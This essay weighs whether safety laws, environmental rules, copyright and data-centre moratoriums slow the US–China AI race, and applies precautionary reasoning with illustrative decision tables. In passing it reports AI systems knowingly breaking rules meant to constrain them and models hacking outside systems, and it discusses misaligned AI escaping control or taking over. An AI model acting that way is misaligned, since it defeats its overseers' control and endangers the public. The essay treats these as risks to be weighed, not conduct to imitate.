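The White House became less relaxed about AI in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding security flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the administration was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. David Sacks still argued that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", in a post that the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) quoted.

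The result was a mix of light rules and one very heavy intervention. In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called this use of export controls unprecedented. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that in August officials finished a framework under which companies can submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release. Officials did not publish the framework, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only the companies that might take part would know the details.

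The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the document, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Basu reported that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for a binding law. Sacks treated the accord as a sign that the companies were already taking responsibility.

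On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It is hard to know whether a law would have prevented this, but the accord relies on companies to prevent this kind of failure on their own.

The accord also weakens the claim that safety rules would mean losing the race. If the six companies keep their promises, they will pay for outside evaluators and audits anyway, so a law requiring the same things would add little to their costs. It would mainly burden a company that had planned to break its promise. But if the promises are too expensive to keep, the accord gives the public little protection.

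### What do safety rules cost?

In 2025, Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much safety laws would slow AI in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, which have similar requirements. The largest developers must publish a safety policy and the rules their models should follow, and they cannot punish employees who report violations. They must also test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help someone make a biological weapon, and tell the government if so.

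METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit groups that run such tests, had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year by Alexander's estimate. He allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the testing would add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the true figure about tenfold, to 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for safety campaigners' likely next requests, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

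The United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China when Alexander was writing. If training becomes 2% more expensive, a developer can afford about 2% less of it, and the American advantage falls from 10 times to about 9.8. Epoch AI's 2026 figures suggest an advantage of about 7.2 times, which the same 2% would reduce to about 7.1. The two ratios may not measure quite the same thing, but the added expense changes either one very little.

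A loss of compute is easier to judge as a delay. If American compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by a factor of 2.5^t in t years. After the country loses a share x of its compute, growth makes up the loss when 2.5^t = 1/(1 − x). For a loss of 2%, t is ln(1/0.98) divided by ln 2.5, or 0.0202/0.916, which is 0.022 years, or about 8 days.

| Share of compute lost | Time to make it up |
|---|---|
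| 1% | 4 days |
| 2% | 8 days |
| 10% | 42 days |
| 20% | 89 days |

The eight-day delay that Alexander estimates is about 3% of the eight-month American lead that CAISI measured in the spring of 2026. Even if the estimate is five times too low, the delay would be about six weeks.

His percentages depend on how much training costs. Testing that costs $25 million is 0.1% of $25 billion but 2.5% of $1 billion, so the same rule is a bigger burden for a developer that trains cheaper models. The California and New York laws reduce this problem by covering only the biggest companies.

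Alexander compares safety rules with the sale of American chips to China, which matters far more to the race. He cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which projected that direct sales of a powerful Nvidia chip could cut the American advantage in newly added compute from between 10 and 30 times to about two times. A drop from ten times to two equals about 21 months of growth at the same rate. Yet some of the people who warned most loudly that safety rules would help China, including Sacks, had also worked to loosen the limits on chip sales. Alexander concludes that their concern about the race does not explain their positions. He also thinks safety rules might extend the American lead, because SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their models from theft and location-tracking chips would be harder to smuggle.

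### When a rule costs time

Alexander's method works for rules that cost money, but it can miss a delay almost entirely. Suppose Congress required the government to test every frontier model for 90 days before its release. If the government paid for the tests, the developer's costs would barely change, but customers would still get each model 90 days later. That delay is as long as the setback from losing a fifth of the country's compute, and more than a third of an eight-month lead.

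The effect on the race depends on what the developer can do while it waits. If it can use the new model internally and start training the next one, the public gets each model 90 days late, but the delay does not grow with each release. If the law also stops the company from using the untested model in its own research, the delays can add up. A company that builds two generations of models a year, each with the help of the last, could lose up to 180 days every year. As AI takes over more AI research, this second kind of law slows a country in a race much more. It may also become more useful, because the model's work inside the company could itself go wrong.

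The main requirements Alexander describes impose no fixed waiting period, and the White House's 30-day window is optional. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June was therefore a more direct interruption than anything in the state laws Trump had set out to override. His administration evidently thought some delays were justified.

### Is regulation a drag at all?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the general argument against regulation the "Regulation Sacrifice". This is the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than early oversight could, so a country should win the race first and fix problems later. He says this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than rushing takes away. He argues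 that deregulation fails even as a way to win the race, though he does not dispute that there is one.

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that good regulation can speed up innovation. Britain's financial regulator let new companies test products under supervision, and those that took part got authorisation 40% faster than usual. The US Food and Drug Administration's typical review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years, because companies got fixed deadlines and clear expectations about evidence. Abiri also disputes that Chinese developers are free of rules. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it, although most leading Chinese models later passed assessment in weeks.

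These examples show that regulators can speed up an existing process, but they are weaker evidence that adding a new one would speed anything up. American drug companies already needed approval before 1992, and the reform shortened the wait. An AI company that can release a model whenever it likes has no such wait to shorten. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. His evidence refutes the claim that all oversight is crippling, but it does not show that oversight of frontier AI would not slow development.

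Abiri accepts that bad rules can do serious damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Small banks suffered most, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines.

The industry's best reply is that even if a single safety law is cheap to comply with, a company that sells AI nationwide may face dozens of them, and they may conflict. Reporting the same information on three states' different forms wastes a company's time. If one state requires a model to do something that another forbids, the company cannot sell the same model in both. Large developers can hire more lawyers, but a start-up may decide not to sell in a state at all. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claimed that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion, as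 S&P Global (2025) reported. The claim comes from an interested party, and an estimate of federal spending cannot be converted into months of AI progress.

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety bill, agrees that a patchwork of state laws is undesirable in the long run. But he told Tech Brew (*Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*, 2025) that state lawmakers had worked together to keep their laws fairly uniform, and that what mattered was whether Congress was solving the problem. California answered that it regulates technology more than most states and is still home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, a figure from a letter to Congress published by the California Attorney General (2025). Those companies may stay for the engineers and investors despite the rules, so the figure shows only that the rules have not yet driven them out.

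The complaint about conflicting laws is stronger against rules on how people use AI. Colorado's 2024 law, which Trump's order singles out, requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess every year whether it discriminates. Alexander thinks laws like this could do more harm in the race than safety rules, because they discourage thousands of small organisations from adopting AI, and China hopes to win by adopting it faster. Lost adoption is hard to measure in compute, and so is the harm to someone whom a biased system turns down for a job.

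### Environmental rules

The industry also complains that it cannot get enough power, and waiting for power can delay AI directly and for a long time. A finished data centre contributes nothing without a grid connection. New power plants also have to queue for a connection, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that those that opened in 2023 had typically applied nearly five years earlier.

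In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House said environmental permitting made it almost impossible to build quickly enough. It proposed to exempt more data-centre projects from detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act, look into a nationwide water permit for them, and weaken rules under the Clean Air Act and other laws. It also offered federal land for data centres and power plants and promised to reject "radical climate dogma". On the same day, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts. The order also revoked Biden's order of that January, which had offered federal land to AI developers if they brought enough clean power with them.

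Faster permits help some projects much more than others. The National Environmental Policy Act applies only when a project needs federal money, land or approval. A company that builds on private land and buys power from the local utility may never need a federal review, in which case the exemption doesn't help it. The exemption helps more if the data centre depends on a power line across federal land, because a full review can take two years or longer. The case for deferring environmental review is strongest for projects like this, although a faster review would also save time.

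Repealing limits on power-plant emissions has a weaker connection to the race. Rules that the Environmental Protection Agency issued in 2024 would have required new gas plants that run most of the time, and coal plants expected to stay open for the long term, to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide. The agency estimated net benefits of up to $370 billion over two decades. In June 2025 it proposed to repeal the limits. Its administrator had already made turning the United States into the AI capital of the world an official agency goal. But the requirement to capture carbon would not have begun until 2032. If the race is decided before then, the requirement could have delayed the plants that mattered only by deterring investors who were looking further ahead. Investors in new gas plants already faced a more immediate obstacle, because turbine manufacturers had several years of orders to fill.

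In the plan, the White House told officials to remove references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from a federal framework for managing AI risks. This could not have sped up AI, because the framework was voluntary and so had not held up any developer.

### Electricity bills and data-centre moratoriums

Demand for power has raised household electricity bills. Wholesale prices near some data centres rose by as much as 267% in five years, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026). That is the most extreme case, and wholesale prices are only part of a household's bill. The same article cites Cornell researchers who found that data-centre operators pay only about 38% of the cost of new lines, equipment and other infrastructure linked to their growth, while other customers pay the rest.

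PJM is the electricity market for all or part of 13 states. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and planned data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving enough generating capacity for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million people, though businesses pay some of it.

Making the companies pay instead would barely slow them. The $9.3 billion is 1.4% of the $650 billion that four American technology companies planned to spend on AI in 2026, and losing 1.4% of compute sets a developer back by less than six days. Even a president who puts the race first apparently sees no need for households to subsidise it. In March 2026 technology companies signed voluntary "ratepayer protection pledges" with the White House, promising to buy, bring or build their own power.

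Paying a fair price for scarce power does not solve the problem, because it still leaves less for everyone else. Using power flexibly may help more. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand, about a tenth of the national peak, if the new users cut back for a total of 0.25% of their possible running time. An AI developer that lost 0.25% of its compute would fall behind by about one day a year. The estimate does not account for local transmission bottlenecks, so some sites would still have to wait for new lines.

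Some politicians prefer to stop construction. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium, which freezes permits for new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, for up to a year. Dozens of towns and counties had already passed their own, and lawmakers in 15 states had introduced similar bills (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’: Industry quails at Hochul's data center pause*). In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, halted new grid connections until the state had completed an audit. In November's elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and voted against the industry on 40.

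The industry's supporters responded by citing the race with China. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, said a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China and let them beat us". His warning makes more sense for a national moratorium than for one state's. Suppose New York would have hosted 2% of American AI compute by the end of the year. If none of that compute moved elsewhere, the moratorium would set the country back eight days. If three-quarters of it moved, the delay would be two days. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Long and Webb that the industry's real worry was the precedent.

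A national moratorium could slow AI more than New York's pause. On 17 November a group of House Democrats called for one, in support of a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced earlier in the year. Companies could still put better chips into their existing buildings. But if the moratorium cut the growth of American compute from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold for a year, the country would end the year with 40% less compute than it would have had otherwise. Making that up at the old rate would take almost seven months, nearly all of an eight-month lead. These numbers are invented, and companies might build abroad instead, but the example shows why someone could be unconcerned about New York's pause and still fear a national one.

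The Democrats' bill also asks a priority to wait, in this case AI development. The moratorium would last until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Like Trump's order on state laws, the bill depends on Congress to end the wait, and it sets no date. Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution raise a different objection in the title of their discussion, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. A pause on construction does not affect how companies test or use the AI they already run.

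### Copyright

AI companies train their models on enormous numbers of books, articles and pictures, often without asking the people who made them. In the United States they rely on fair use, a legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". That July, Trump said a country could not have a successful AI programme if it had to pay for every article and book.

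OpenAI made a different argument to the British government. In an April 2025 submission, which Abiri quotes, the company warned that investment and talent would go to countries whose rules encouraged AI development. This argument is about commercial competition for data centres, which Britain could lose to the United States as easily as to China.

The race argument is strongest against an outright ban on training AI on copyrighted writing. If American developers could not use most modern writing and Chinese developers could, American models might become worse in ways that more compute could not fix. Requiring developers to pay for the writing would have a much smaller effect. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 titles. That is 0.23% of the $650 billion of planned AI spending, which corresponds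 to about one day. If the industry had to pay ten such settlements every year, it would lose about nine days.

Licensing can also take time, because a developer might have to find and bargain with millions of owners, some of whom would refuse or never answer. A court could order a company to stop using a model until it had trained a new one without the disputed works, which might take months. A law that let developers use published works at once and pay into a common fund would avoid both delays, but it would take away authors' right to refuse.

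The White House has not consistently treated copyright as an obstacle. It left the subject out of the AI Action Plan, and its December 2025 order on state laws lists respect for copyright among the aims of a future national standard.

### Competing for the same resources

A megawatt that runs a data centre cannot also run a factory or charge electric buses. Data centres also compete with homes, railways and wind farms for transformers and electricians, and with farmers for water in dry places. In these cases a government has to choose who goes first, at least until suppliers can expand.

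Most of the other priorities do not compete with AI in this way. Publishing a safety policy uses no chips, and paying a novelist transfers money without using any power. Protecting whistleblowers uses almost none of the resources needed for a training run. Safety testing does use some compute and skilled staff, which is why Alexander's estimate includes it. The urgency of the race is not enough to justify deferring these priorities, because they can usually be pursued alongside AI development.

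The size of AI investment does not measure what the race has taken from other priorities, although critics sometimes add it up and ask what else the money could have done. Abiri cites figures showing that private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. That money was not diverted from clean water or malaria research. Investors wanted a profit, and if they had not expected one from AI, most of them would have put the money into property or other software, or paid it to their own shareholders as dividends. A government could have raised taxes to fund public goals, but it could have taxed many things other than AI investment.

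Private investment can still indirectly harm a public goal. If data-centre developers outbid a city for electrical transformers, the city's new rail line opens late even though no public money went to AI.

Public money is different because a government can spend it on something else. A state that gives a data centre a tax break has less for schools or for a programme to insulate homes. The same is true of government research budgets and of the hours that legislators and regulators spend on AI permits. The Create AI Act, a bill with supporters in both parties, would make permanent a federal programme that lends computing power to researchers who cannot afford their own. Its cost would also come out of the federal budget, but scientists could use the computing power for other priorities, such as a new battery or vaccine.

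## Does precaution favour racing or restraint?

A company can estimate what a safety law would cost it, but nobody can measure how likely AI is to escape human control, or how likely China is to dominate a country that falls behind. Calculating whether to defer other priorities requires both probabilities. When the odds are this uncertain and one of the outcomes is a disaster, many people think a government should be cautious. This idea is usually called the precautionary principle, although it is a family of rules, all of which call for action against a grave possible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen.

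### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. German officials adopted a forerunner in the mid-1970s, and by 2003 at least fourteen international documents contained versions of the principle, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) noted in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. Its supporters wanted to avoid repeating mistakes like the one over asbestos, an example given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Regulators disregarded signs that asbestos caused lung disease because the link was unproven, and by the time scientists had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

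The weak version of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but doesn't settle what to do. The strong version comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. They wanted the proponent of a risky activity, "rather than the public", to bear the burden of proof.

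Under the weak version, a government could not reject a law on testing AI merely because experts disagree about the danger. Under the strong version, a developer would have to show that its model was safe before training or releasing it. This need not mean certainty, since a regulator can decide how much evidence is enough. A company that may sell a product until someone proves it harmful has a reason not to look for harm. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Noah Sachs considers it a major benefit of the strong version that firms have to research the risks before anyone gets hurt.

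Sunstein thinks the weak version of the precautionary principle is trivial because everybody already follows it. The history of asbestos and the debate about AI suggest that not everybody does. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies the principle in international law, opponents of AI regulation use scientific uncertainty to justify ignoring calls for urgent action. The paper concludes that AI's threat to humanity, though uncertain, could in theory require states to regulate the technology.

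### Precaution on both sides

People who favour restraint want to guard against AI that escapes human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes conservative limits on AI development because researchers cannot reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. If governments wait for clear evidence of danger, the evidence may come from a system that is already too capable to stop.

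They also want to guard against war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a government might keep its submarines and missiles ready to launch at the first ambiguous warning if it merely suspected that its enemy's AI could find them. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker nuclear power that was falling behind might hand launch decisions to AI, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating such decisions.

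Supporters of racing apply the same kind of reasoning to a different danger. The United States cannot be certain that China would use a lead in AI to dominate it, but by the time it had proof it might be unable to respond. Vice President JD Vance, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, worried that if Americans paused they could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the team defending rapid acceleration called technological inferiority the most dangerous risk and argued that an imperfect strategy now was better than a perfect one later.

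Pete Hegseth claimed, under the heading "Speed Wins", that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. The claim appears in a memorandum on AI strategy issued in January 2026 by the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026). He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to get the latest AI models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles.

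Hegseth was writing about how fast the armed forces adopt AI, not about who builds superintelligence first. His comparison still covers very different risks. One project in the memorandum gives staff AI agents for office work, where a badly aligned agent might misfile an invoice. Another uses agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks, where a badly aligned agent might help to kill the wrong people. Hegseth may be right that delay is more dangerous in most of these uses, but he gives no reason to think this is true of all of them.

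### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein objects mainly to the strong version. Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. A regulator who bans a new drug because it might have side effects may leave patients to die of the disease. He calls the principle "literally paralyzing" and thinks it guides people only when they overlook some of the dangers.

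Requiring proof of safety for each option would rule out both racing and holding back for the United States, because American developers cannot prove that racing is safe and critics of racing cannot prove that it is safe to let China get ahead.

Sunstein explains why people who rely on the principle often fail to notice this. They worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and they feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain of the same size. A general who has spent a career studying China can readily imagine a Chinese victory, and an alignment researcher can readily imagine an AI that deceives its makers. Both may sincerely apply the principle and reach opposite conclusions. Both may also give little thought to patients who would have lived if a cure had come sooner. Sunstein's later article, *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), includes homeland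 security and even war among the principle's possible uses, so a government could call bombing a rival's data centre a precaution.

Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This reply works well for asbestos, since insulating a building with another material was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It works less well for the AI race, because supporters of racing and of restraint both fear severe and permanent harm.

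Sachs replies that shifting the burden of proof doesn't require a regulator to eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs. This is a good answer for domestic regulation. Congress could require developers to show that their models meet a safety standard, and consider the drawbacks of delay when setting it. But no authority can place the same burden on both American and Chinese developers. A strict American rule would leave Chinese developers free to continue unless China adopted a similar rule.

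The philosopher Daniel Steel suggests that a usable version of the precautionary principle must not advise against the precaution it recommends. A rule to reject anything that might end in permanent catastrophe fails this test if it rules out both racing and unilateral restraint. It can pass only if there is another option whose worst outcome is tolerable. An agreement under which both countries hold back might be that option.

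### Gardiner's conditions

The maximin rule is one way to make precaution precise. It says to choose the option with the best worst case. It needs no probabilities, but it can be absurdly cautious. If one investment pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, an investor following maximin takes the first because its worst case is one unit better, even if the second is 99% certain to pay 15.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, proposed using maximin only under four conditions:

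1. People cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or can estimate them only very insecurely.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Buying insurance fits these conditions fairly well. A homeowner does not know the chance of a fire, can live without the money spent on the premium, and could not afford to rebuild the house.

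The race largely meets the condition about probabilities. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk, or that it posed none. Nobody has reliable odds for Chinese domination either. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) argued that detailed cost-benefit calculations for climate change are unreliable because society will change unpredictably over the same period. The problem is at least as bad for AI. But governments do know something about the odds. To assess an agreement to hold back, they could at least test how often inspectors find a hidden data centre.

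The condition about gains is harder to meet. If both countries hold back and keep their word, the guaranteed minimum is roughly the present world with present-day AI. Someone with an incurable illness may care a great deal about gains beyond that. The condition is easier to accept for a pause of a few years than for a permanent ban, because a pause would only delay most of the benefits. A delay can look small in the long run. Gardiner quotes an estimate by the economist Thomas Schelling that if fighting climate change permanently cost 2% of national output, American income per head would double by 2062 instead of 2060. Neither racing nor unilateral restraint guarantees an acceptable minimum, so a government choosing either would accept a chance of disaster whether or not it cared about the extra gains.

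Racing and holding back alone also have outcomes that most people would find unacceptable. Racing could end in war or uncontrolled AI. A country that holds back alone could be at the mercy of a rival, or of an AI that the rival builds and cannot control. Agreed restraint is better only if the agreement works. A country might cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly made biological weapons after joining the 1972 treaty banning them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also concedes that the limits it proposes might fail if researchers found a way to build AI with far less computing power. Agreed restraint has an acceptable worst case only if the countries can catch cheating in time to respond.

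The requirement to count only realistic outcomes causes the most disagreement. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems have already knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them, but some officials regard AI that escapes control as science fiction. Gardiner noticed in 2004 that some sceptics held climate models to a high standard while trusting economic models that were no more reliable. An official applies a similar double standard if he believes forecasts that AI will let China rule the world but dismisses forecasts that AI could escape control. So does anyone who fears a takeover by AI but finds a takeover by a government with AI far-fetched.

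*There is no core to precaution*, a direct reply to Gardiner, argues that no single rule or formula can capture what precaution means, and points instead to the varied practices of navigators. Martin Peterson claimed in 2006 to have proved that any serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice. His critics answered that he assumed people could at least compare the likelihoods and values of outcomes, and that this is often impossible when they need precaution most. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his results to many such cases. These results are a reason not to treat maximin as a general theory of choice, but a government might still find it useful for a single decision.

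### Three options and three states of the world

A simplified example with invented values shows what the rule recommends. Suppose the United States can race, hold back alone, or agree with its rival that both will hold back. A willing rival would keep such an agreement but would keep building AI without one. A determined rival would race even after agreeing not to. AI built in the next few years might be controllable, or it might escape its builders' control.

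The present world scores 0.

| | Willing rival, controllable AI | Determined rival, controllable AI | Willing rival, uncontrollable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 20 | 10 | −100 |
| **Hold back alone** | −10 | −50 | −100 |
| **Agree to hold back** | 5 | −30 | 0 |

If advanced AI can be controlled, racing brings its benefits early. A country that holds back alone falls behind, and a determined rival then dominates it. If the rival breaks an agreement to hold back, inspectors notice late, and the United States recovers only part of the ground it lost.

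The worst case is −100 for racing, −100 for holding back alone and −30 for the agreement, so a government following maximin chooses the agreement. Some economists prefer to minimise the largest regret, which takes some account of missed benefits. Regret is the gap between what a choice brings and what the best choice would have brought in the same circumstances. The largest regret is 100 for both racing and holding back alone, and 40 for the agreement, so the government again chooses the agreement.

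To calculate expected values, the government needs probabilities. Suppose its advisers all put the chance of a determined rival at 40%. Optimists about AI put the chance that it is uncontrollable at 5%, which leaves 55% for a willing rival and controllable AI. On their figures, racing is worth 0.55 × 20 + 0.40 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 10. Pessimists put the chance of uncontrollable AI at 30%.

| | Worst case | Expected value, optimists | Expected value, pessimists |
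|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | −100 | 10 | −20 |
| **Hold back alone** | −100 | −30.5 | −53 |
| **Agree to hold back** | −30 | −9.25 | −10.5 |

The pessimists' figure favours the agreement, as maximin does, but the optimists' figure favours racing by a wide margin. With these values, the agreement has a higher expected value than racing once the chance of uncontrollable AI exceeds about 22%. If losing control scored −1,000 instead of −100, because it could mean extinction, the threshold would fall to about 2.5%. Maximin favours the agreement even if the chance is one in a billion, so anyone who trusts the optimists' figure will find the rule hard to defend. Someone who thinks 5% and 30% are both guesses has more reason to use it.

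In the table, holding back alone never does better than racing, but only because of the assumption that the rival ignores American restraint unless it has signed an agreement. If the rival is more likely to hold back when the United States does, holding back alone becomes more attractive.

Instead of using maximin, the government could give every column the same probability and compare expected values. The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that this gives the same answers as Gardiner's rule wherever that rule applies. It does so here, where the agreement scores about −8 and racing about −23. But the result depends on how the government divides the possibilities into columns. A determined rival might cheat by hiding a data centre, stealing a model or moving work abroad. If each of these gets its own column with the same values as before, there are five columns, each with a probability of 20%.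 Racing then scores −10 and the agreement −17, so the recommendation switches to racing even though nobody has learned anything new about the rival.

Maximin depends just as heavily on which columns count as realistic. If officials leave out uncontrollable AI, the worst case is 10 for racing and −30 for the agreement, so precaution favours racing. It also favours racing if they keep all three columns but consider defeat worse than losing control. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Such officials might score a broken agreement at −120 in the table, which would give racing the best worst case even though it could end in extinction.

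A fourth column could combine a determined rival with uncontrollable AI. Every option would score −100 in it, because the rival would build the AI whatever the United States did. Maximin alone could not then choose between the three options, because they would share the same worst case. This is more a flaw in the rule than a reason for despair. An outcome that is equally bad under every option gives no reason to prefer one of them, and it does not affect comparisons of regret or expected value.

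### Five catastrophic risks

In the table, the danger from AI is a single event. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there are several dangers, and that racing makes them worse by leaving less time and effort to reduce them. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm.

Misaligned AI could take over, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal it might have. People who control well-aligned AI could use it to dominate everyone else. A state could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI, especially if the rival could not credibly promise not to use it for conquest. Rapid advances could weaken one institution after another until they could not recover and collapsed together. People could lose control by handing more and more decisions to AI systems to keep up with competitors, even if each system did what its user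 asked.

Modest risks can add up to a large one. If the five risks are independent and each has probability p, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − p)^5. At an illustrative 3% each, that chance is about 14%. If racing raised each to 5%, it would be about 23%.

Solving alignment would remove only the danger of misaligned takeover. If the other four dangers each had a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would still be about 19%. Aligned AI might help people deal with them, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that progress in machine learning could by itself produce a political settlement between Washington and Beijing or keep bad actors from getting AGI. The dangers can also return after a country wins the race. A government that avoided misusing its AI in the first year could still misuse it in the tenth. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance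 of at least one over 20 years would be about 18%.

### What if the risks are not independent?

The total would be smaller if the same circumstances caused several catastrophes. The chance of any catastrophe would be 5% if all five always happened together, and 25% if no two could happen together.

All five risks do depend on AI becoming very powerful. Suppose there is a 50% chance of that, and each risk is 10% if it happens and zero otherwise. Each risk is then 5% overall, and the shared assumption lowers the total only a little, to about 20% from the 23% it would be if the risks were fully independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that supporters of racing already accept this assumption, since they expect AI to be powerful enough to bring world domination. For someone who is sure of it, each risk in this example is 10% and the total is about 41%.

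Some of the risks may fall as others rise. If AI turns out to be easy to control, misaligned takeover becomes less likely but misuse becomes more likely, because the AI will also obey a tyrant. Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction may neglect the risk of losing control, but may also see less reason to start a preventive war. Carelessness, by contrast, could make several catastrophes more likely at once. Nobody knows how these effects balance, so the calculation supports the claim that the total risk is larger than any single risk, but not any particular figure for the total.

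### Risks that remain without a race

Many of these dangers could arise without a race between states. Companies competing at home could make people dependent on AI, and a government with no rival could misuse it. The case against racing should therefore rest only on the risk that racing adds. In the example, the total risk rises from 14% to 23%, so the race adds about nine percentage points.

A country that stops alone removes even less of the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that most of the risks are present even if only the rival races. Suppose each of the five risks would then be 4.5%, for a total of about 21%. By stopping, the United States would reduce the danger by only about two points and would make its own defeat more likely, so a hawk could reasonably think stopping is not worth it.

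*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which a catastrophe harms every competitor equally. In this model, making the catastrophe more likely does not stop the race, because a country that expects to suffer the same harm whether it or its rival builds the dangerous system gains no safety by letting the rival go first. This reasoning is weaker if an extra competitor makes the catastrophe more likely, as it does in the example, or if one country would take more care than the other.

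Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a country's conduct affects how likely its rival is to race. If American restraint had a 50% chance of leading China to stop as well, the expected total risk would be halfway between 14% and 21%. Holding back would then reduce the risk by about five percentage points instead of two, and a verified agreement that both countries kept would reduce it by nearly nine.

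## Can the other priorities wait until advanced AI exists?

Many people who want to put off other aims still value them, but expect advanced AI to make them cheaper to achieve. This is an argument about sequencing, which means choosing the order in which to pursue several goals when pursuing one first changes the cost or chance of achieving the others. The argument applies even to a country with no rivals, which would still have a reason to build AI first if AI will make clean energy almost free.

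A government can build AI first and then use it on its other problems, or put safety first and build the most powerful systems afterwards. It can also pursue both together, limiting AI development to a pace that safety research and lawmaking can match.

### Schmidt's bet on AI and the climate

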